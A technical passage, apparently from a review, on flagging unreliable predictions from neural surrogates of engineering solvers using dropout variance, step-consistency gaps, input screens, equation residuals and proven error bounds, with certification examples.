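Each additional bad prediction caught takes more solver runs than the one before. Going from a 1% to a 10% false-alarm rate takes about 24 extra runs per extra catch, and the last step in the table takes about 570. If a miss is as bad as N solver runs, a case is worth sending back when the probability that its prediction is bad exceeds 1/N. For N = 100, the best threshold in this example sends back about 2,270 cases and misses 22 bad ones.

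All of this depends on how well the variance ranks bad predictions above good ones. In Ebert and colleagues' vortex test, dropout scored an AUROC of 0.61 for recognising the distant region. A flag with that AUROC and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only 19 of the 100 bad predictions, and 0.90% of the accepted cases would be bad, hardly better than without a flag.

If the solver runs only on flagged cases, the user never sees the bad predictions that the variance failed to flag. Running the solver on a random sample of accepted cases as well lets the user estimate how common these are. If the sample has 299 cases and all their predictions are good, then fewer than 1% of accepted predictions are bad, with 95% confidence.

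### Searching for the best design

The 0.45% applies to queries chosen independently of the surrogate's errors. Using the surrogate to search for the best design breaks that condition, because the search favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

Suppose 1,000 bumper designs all have a true intrusion of 180 mm, and the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 173.5 mm on average. If the design with the lowest prediction is chosen, its predicted intrusion will be about 6.5 mm too low on average, even though the surrogate has no bias over the whole set. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

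Flagging does not remove the effect. Of the 40 bad predictions that pass unflagged in the example above, perhaps 20 make a design look better than it is. If those errors are larger than the real differences between designs, the best-looking accepted design, which the engineer intends to build, will almost certainly be one of those 20, even though only 0.45% of all accepted predictions are bad.

In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power modules for electronics, the surrogate's largest errors in the stress on the ceramic layer occurred at the edges of the design space. The optimizers moved to those edges, and the predicted stresses for the lowest-stress designs were about a quarter too low. Running the solver on the chosen designs, adding the results to the training set and searching again removed most of the error in two rounds. The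 search still found no design with lower stress than the best one already in the database.

*HFORD* (2026), on tiny inductive components for chips, calls the same problem the "optimization illusion". The surrogate was accurate on held-out runs and predicted that its best design would meet the target. The solver's curve for that design had a similar shape, but its peak had shifted enough to miss the target.

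An engineer can make the search more cautious by minimising $\hat\mu + k\hat\sigma$ instead of $\hat\mu$. With $k = 2$, a design with a predicted intrusion of 175 mm and a standard deviation of 1 mm beats one with 172 mm and 4 mm. This works only if the error bar is wide where the surrogate is too optimistic, which was often not the case for dropout outside the training range. Dropout did better in *Dflow-SUR* (2025), which presents a method for designing aerodynamic shapes. Using a dropout rate of 1% and 20 passes, the paper reports a large dropout spread for a rival search method that drifted away from the training shapes, while the spread for the new method stayed near its training average. This is evidence that dropout can warn of drift during a search. The further inference that the surrogate's guidance had become inaccurate there is based on the spread itself.

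The safest rule is to run the solver on every design the search proposes, whatever its error bar. That takes a few runs per search, and the results go into the next round of training.

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search gains by using the surrogate's uncertainty to decide when to call the solver. They designed patterned metal surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Their grid allows about 35 trillion symmetrical patterns, and they had solver results for 10,000. A search that used only the surrogate found a good design less than 10% of the time. Calling the solver according to the surrogate's uncertainty raised this to more than 50%, with a tenth of the computation needed when using the solver alone. They estimated the uncertainty from violations of physical laws, with disagreement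 among ten networks as the alternative. Their network has dropout layers, but they did not use dropout to estimate uncertainty.

### Two tests with a solver behind the surrogate

Engineers at Arup, a British engineering firm, used dropout to help designers decide when to run a full simulation. Luxton, Weerasinghe and Kannan (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Surrogates for Early Stage Design Prototyping*, trained a surrogate to predict the vibration frequencies of steel building frames from six numbers that describe how many bays the frame has in each direction and how long its members are. The data came from 1,978 frames analysed with the firm's own solver. When the user changes a frame with sliders, the software makes 150 dropout passes in under 40 milliseconds. It then colours the frame on a scale from green to red, with red meaning that the 95% interval is wide relative to the prediction.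 If the frame turns red, the user can reject the prediction and run the full simulation.

The intervals widened as the errors grew, including on frames outside the training range, and they widened faster than those of another method that adds noise to the weights during training. Dividing the spread by the prediction is sensible for dropout because the spread tends to grow with the size of the output. But Luxton and colleagues do not count the green frames that were badly wrong, so their test gives neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate needed for the arithmetic above.

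Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, published in May, ran the whole arrangement and measured the error that remained. Their surrogate takes the state $s$ of a system and predicts its state after any time $T$ in one step. To find doubtful cases, they compare one long step with two half steps:

$$\hat e(s,T) = \big\lVert f_\theta(s,T) - f_\theta\big(f_\theta(s,T/2),\,T/2\big)\big\rVert$$

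An exact solver would give the same state both ways, so a large gap between the surrogate's two answers means that at least one is wrong. Mapping these gaps takes two extra passes and needs no separate error model. The method was tested on a chemical reaction with moving fronts, gas flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing in a box.

Sending the quarter of cases with the largest average gap to the solver reduced the surrogate's remaining error by 43% to 52%. Sending a random quarter would have reduced it by 25%. The combined system was about three times as fast as the solver. With a quarter of the cases going back to the solver, it could not have been more than four times as fast, even though the surrogate alone was 72 times as fast on the chemical reaction and 26 times as fast on the gas flow.

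Lakshmanan and Chopra also compared rankings. They counted a case as bad if its error was in the worst quarter, and the table shows the AUROC averaged over the three longest prediction times in each system.

| Score used for ranking | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gap between one step and two, main results | 0.82 |
| The same gap, average of three retrained surrogates | 0.77 |
| Second network trained to predict the error | 0.78 |
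| Ensemble of three networks | 0.77 |
| Locally scaled conformal intervals | 0.69 |
| Steepness of the predicted field (not defined for the ball) | 0.68 |
| Disagreement after small random changes to the input | 0.49 |

They conclude that the gap ranks errors best, but its lead disappears when they retrain the surrogate. They state that the main results agree with the averages over three training runs, but for the gas flow the main results are 0.92 to 0.98 and the averages are 0.72 to 0.78. The gap is still a good choice because it needs one network instead of three. The study did not compare the gap with dropout, so it does not show how a dropout flag would have done on the same cases.

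Their appendix also shows how such a check can fail completely. Networks trained only to make the gap small learned to return their input unchanged, so one long step and two half steps agreed perfectly but the prediction was useless. Any error that is consistent across step lengths, such as a front that always moves at half its true speed, also leaves no gap.

### Choosing the next training runs

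The same ranking can decide which solver runs to add to the training set, which engineers call active learning. Bajracharya, Toledo-Marín and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Study on Active Learning of Smart Surrogates for Scientific Simulations*, tested dropout for this on the steady spread of a substance from two sources across a 100 by 100 grid. They trained a surrogate on a small starting set, scored the remaining candidates, added the highest-scoring batch, retrained and repeated. The dropout score was the variance over $k$ passes, averaged over the $N$ grid points:

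$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\big(\hat y_{rj}-\bar y_j\big)^2$$

Bajracharya and colleagues compared selecting inputs by dropout variance with random choice, with choosing inputs as different from each other as possible, and with ranking candidates by the surrogate's estimated loss. Selecting by uncertainty could reach a given accuracy with fewer simulations, especially when candidates were ranked by estimated loss, though the gain depended on the type of network. The results are therefore more encouraging for active learning than for dropout. They had solved all 20,000 cases beforehand and treated the solutions as unknown, so the test measures the quality of the selection, not the solver time saved.

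*Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) applies dropout to a model of a building's energy use. At each step, the method picks the control setting with the largest dropout variance, observes what the building does and retrains. Dropout suits such frequent retraining because there is only one network to train. The paper also warns that the variance may be too small far from the training data, in which case the method would not collect data there.

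Solver runs chosen for their high variance improve the training set, but they cannot calibrate conformal intervals. The conformal guarantee assumes random draws, and these runs are not a random sample of the surrogate's future cases. NVIDIA recommends combining selection by uncertainty with random sampling to keep the training set representative.

### Screening the input

Another kind of check, an input screen, compares a new case with the training inputs before the surrogate runs, so it does not use the spread of the network's predictions. The screen in NVIDIA's *Guardrails* reduces each three-dimensional shape to 22 numbers, including its position, size, surface areas and moments of inertia, and fits a probability density to these numbers over the training shapes. It warns about a new shape that is less typical than 99% of the training shapes and rejects one that is less typical than 99.9%.

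A second screen, inside the network, records the lowest and highest value of each global parameter, such as flow speed or thickness scale, and measures the distance from a new shape's internal representation to its ten nearest neighbours from training. The threshold is 1.5 times the 99th percentile of this distance among the training shapes. The screen prints a warning but does not stop the calculation, so someone has to connect it to the solver.

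Unlike dropout, input screens account for distance from the training data, but simple ones miss some unfamiliar designs. If two steel thicknesses always rose together in the training runs, a range check on each one will pass a design with one thin part and one thick part. The density model has a similar problem if it is a single bell curve, as in NVIDIA's example. If the training shapes form two clusters, the curve may peak between them, so a shape in the gap is scored as typical. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids both problems as long as the representation preserves the differences between the new design and the training designs.

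Input screens cannot detect bad predictions on familiar inputs, and they also send the solver unfamiliar cases that the surrogate would have predicted well. The distance-based flag that Jeong and colleagues used for reactor accidents caught every failure but sent 63% of all cases to the solver.

### Checking the output against the equations

When the governing equations are known, a program can insert the surrogate's output and measure how far it is from satisfying them. The mismatch is called the residual. For Xue and colleagues' metal surfaces, the reflected wave $R$ and the transmitted wave $T$ are complex numbers that must satisfy

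$$1+\mathrm{Re}(R)=\mathrm{Re}(T), \qquad \mathrm{Im}(R)=\mathrm{Im}(T)$$

and the sum of the two violations was their uncertainty. It takes one network and one pass, and it improved the search considerably. Agreement with the equations proves little, however. A surrogate that returned $T = 1$ and $R = 0$ for every design, as though the surface were not there, would satisfy both equations exactly.

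A full set of equations with boundary conditions has only one solution in many problems, so a residual of exactly zero would settle the matter. Surrogates never reach zero, and a small residual can hide a large error. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, published in June, explain why. Write a linear problem as $Au = f$, with true solution $u^*$. Let $v$ be the unit vector that $A$ shrinks the most, by a factor $\sigma_{\min}$, and add an error $\alpha v$ to the solution:

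$$\lVert A(u^*+\alpha v) - f\rVert = \alpha\,\sigma_{\min}, \qquad \lVert (u^*+\alpha v) - u^*\rVert = \alpha$$

If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.001, an error of 10 can produce a residual as small as 0.01. Problems with a very small $\sigma_{\min}$ relative to the largest such factor are called ill-conditioned. They include high-frequency waves and low-viscosity flows. For nonlinear equations, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound for small residuals.

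In their experiments on one type of turbulent flow, adjusting a trained surrogate on each test case to reduce the residual cut the residual by a factor of 72 but raised the average error from 8% to 21%. On a less ill-conditioned flow, the same adjustment reduced the error from 3.6% to 1.2%, and from 56% to 1.5% when the driving force was changed. Residuals can therefore be a good check for some equations and a misleading one for others, and the engineer needs to know which kind the problem involves. The proof concerns the worst direction of error, so it does not show how often a surrogate's errors point that way.

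Training data can also weaken the residual check. NVIDIA notes that solver results leave some residual, so a surrogate that reproduces them perfectly still has a nonzero residual. Surrogates for crash or particle simulations often do not output the quantities needed to compute a residual. A dose map, for example, does not contain the protons' directions and energies.

### Error bounds with a proof

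For a narrower class of equations, a program can compute a guaranteed bound on the error from the output alone. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, published in November, demonstrated this for an electrode in contact with heart tissue. The electric potential $u$ satisfies $\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla u)=0$, where $\sigma$ is now the conductivity. The surrogate returns two fields: a potential $v$ with exactly the right values on the electrodes, and a current $F$ that conserves charge exactly. A classical theorem then gives

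$$\lVert \sigma\nabla v - F\rVert^2 = \lVert \sigma\nabla v-\sigma\nabla u\rVert^2 + \lVert F-\sigma\nabla u\rVert^2$$

The left side contains only the surrogate's output, so we can compute it without knowing $u$, and neither error on the right can exceed it. The energies of the two fields also give lower and upper bounds on the electrode's impedance, which a separate program computes with rounding errors included.

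The guarantee holds for any output, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Dovelos tested small networks that predict a few coefficients of fixed field shapes from one or two inputs. Inside the training range, the limits were at most 0.0021% apart. Outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% apart, and the true impedance always lay between them. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% missed it in all 14 tests outside the range.

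A flag based on such a bound cannot miss an unreliable prediction, because if the limits are less than 1% apart, the impedance is known to within 1%. But it can raise false alarms, and it takes computing time. For a neural operator with small average errors, the gap between the limits was at first more than 1,000 times the impedance, because tiny differences between neighbouring points on a very fine grid produced large false currents. After Dovelos changed the operator's output mesh and training loss and gave it more frequency components, the gap was 0.57% to 0.84% in all 12 tests inside the training range. In all eight tests outside that range, the gap was too wide to be useful, so all of those cases would go to the solver. Predicting and checking took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for solving and checking, so the surrogate saved very little time on this two-dimensional problem.

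The proof requires equations that are linear, steady and elliptic, as in electrostatics, steady heat conduction and Darcy flow. Dovelos expects similar bounds for some nonlinear materials. The proof does not cover crashes, turbulent flow or proton transport. The bound also applies only to the stated equations, and experiments must test whether those equations describe the tissue correctly.

The same program can check the solver that receives the flagged cases. Dovelos planted five bugs in a correct solver, one of which changed the impedance by only 0.2%. All five versions still converged as a correct solver would when the mesh was refined, which is the usual test, but the bounds or the check of the boundary values exposed every bug.

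### Certification and the safe side

Safety cases also require errors to fall on the safe side, which a symmetrical error bar does not ensure. In Mendizábal Sanz's book on nuclear safety for Spain's regulator, the original code makes the predictions and surrogates have a supporting role. In one aviation example, the surrogate would supply the result.

Airliners pump nitrogen-enriched air into their fuel tanks to reduce the risk of explosion. *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues from Ghent University and Boeing, describes how the US rule 14 CFR 25.981(b) governs approval of these systems. The analysis simulates more than 10,000 randomly varied flights to estimate how much of the time a fleet's tanks are flammable. The researchers trained surrogates on three-quarters of 12,000 such flights and tested them on the rest.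 They consider rigorous uncertainty estimates and conservative predictions essential for regulatory approval, and they place the work within the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's plans for assuring machine learning in safety-critical systems.

A minute counts as flammable if at least one tank temperature is in the flammable range and at least one oxygen level is above a limit. An engineer can make the surrogate more cautious by widening the temperature range and lowering the oxygen limit, which produces more false alarms but fewer missed flammable minutes. Setting a threshold on the error bar involves the same trade-off.

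Their best version, an ensemble, classified 99.97% of minutes correctly. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because only about 0.7% of minutes are flammable (calculated from the published scores). The ensemble missed 1.4% of the flammable minutes, and 2.5% of the minutes it called flammable were not. Its predicted total of flammable minutes is the true total multiplied by the share of flammable minutes it found, divided by the share of its flammable calls that were correct. It therefore overstates the total by about 1%, which is on the safe side. By the same calculation, the group's earlier general-purpose surrogate understates the total by 0.3%.

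An engineer could also use the error bars to add the caution, counting a minute as flammable if any temperature and oxygen level within the intervals would make it flammable. The intervals must then be the right size, and a good ranking is not enough. Heidari and colleagues compared 100 dropout passes with ensembles and with networks trained to predict the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Ensembles gave the most reliable intervals, although they were sometimes overconfident and needed about 23 networks before coverage stopped improving. The percentile networks gave wider intervals. Dropout's coverage was inconsistent across the outputs, and the researchers judged its suitability for this use to be limited.
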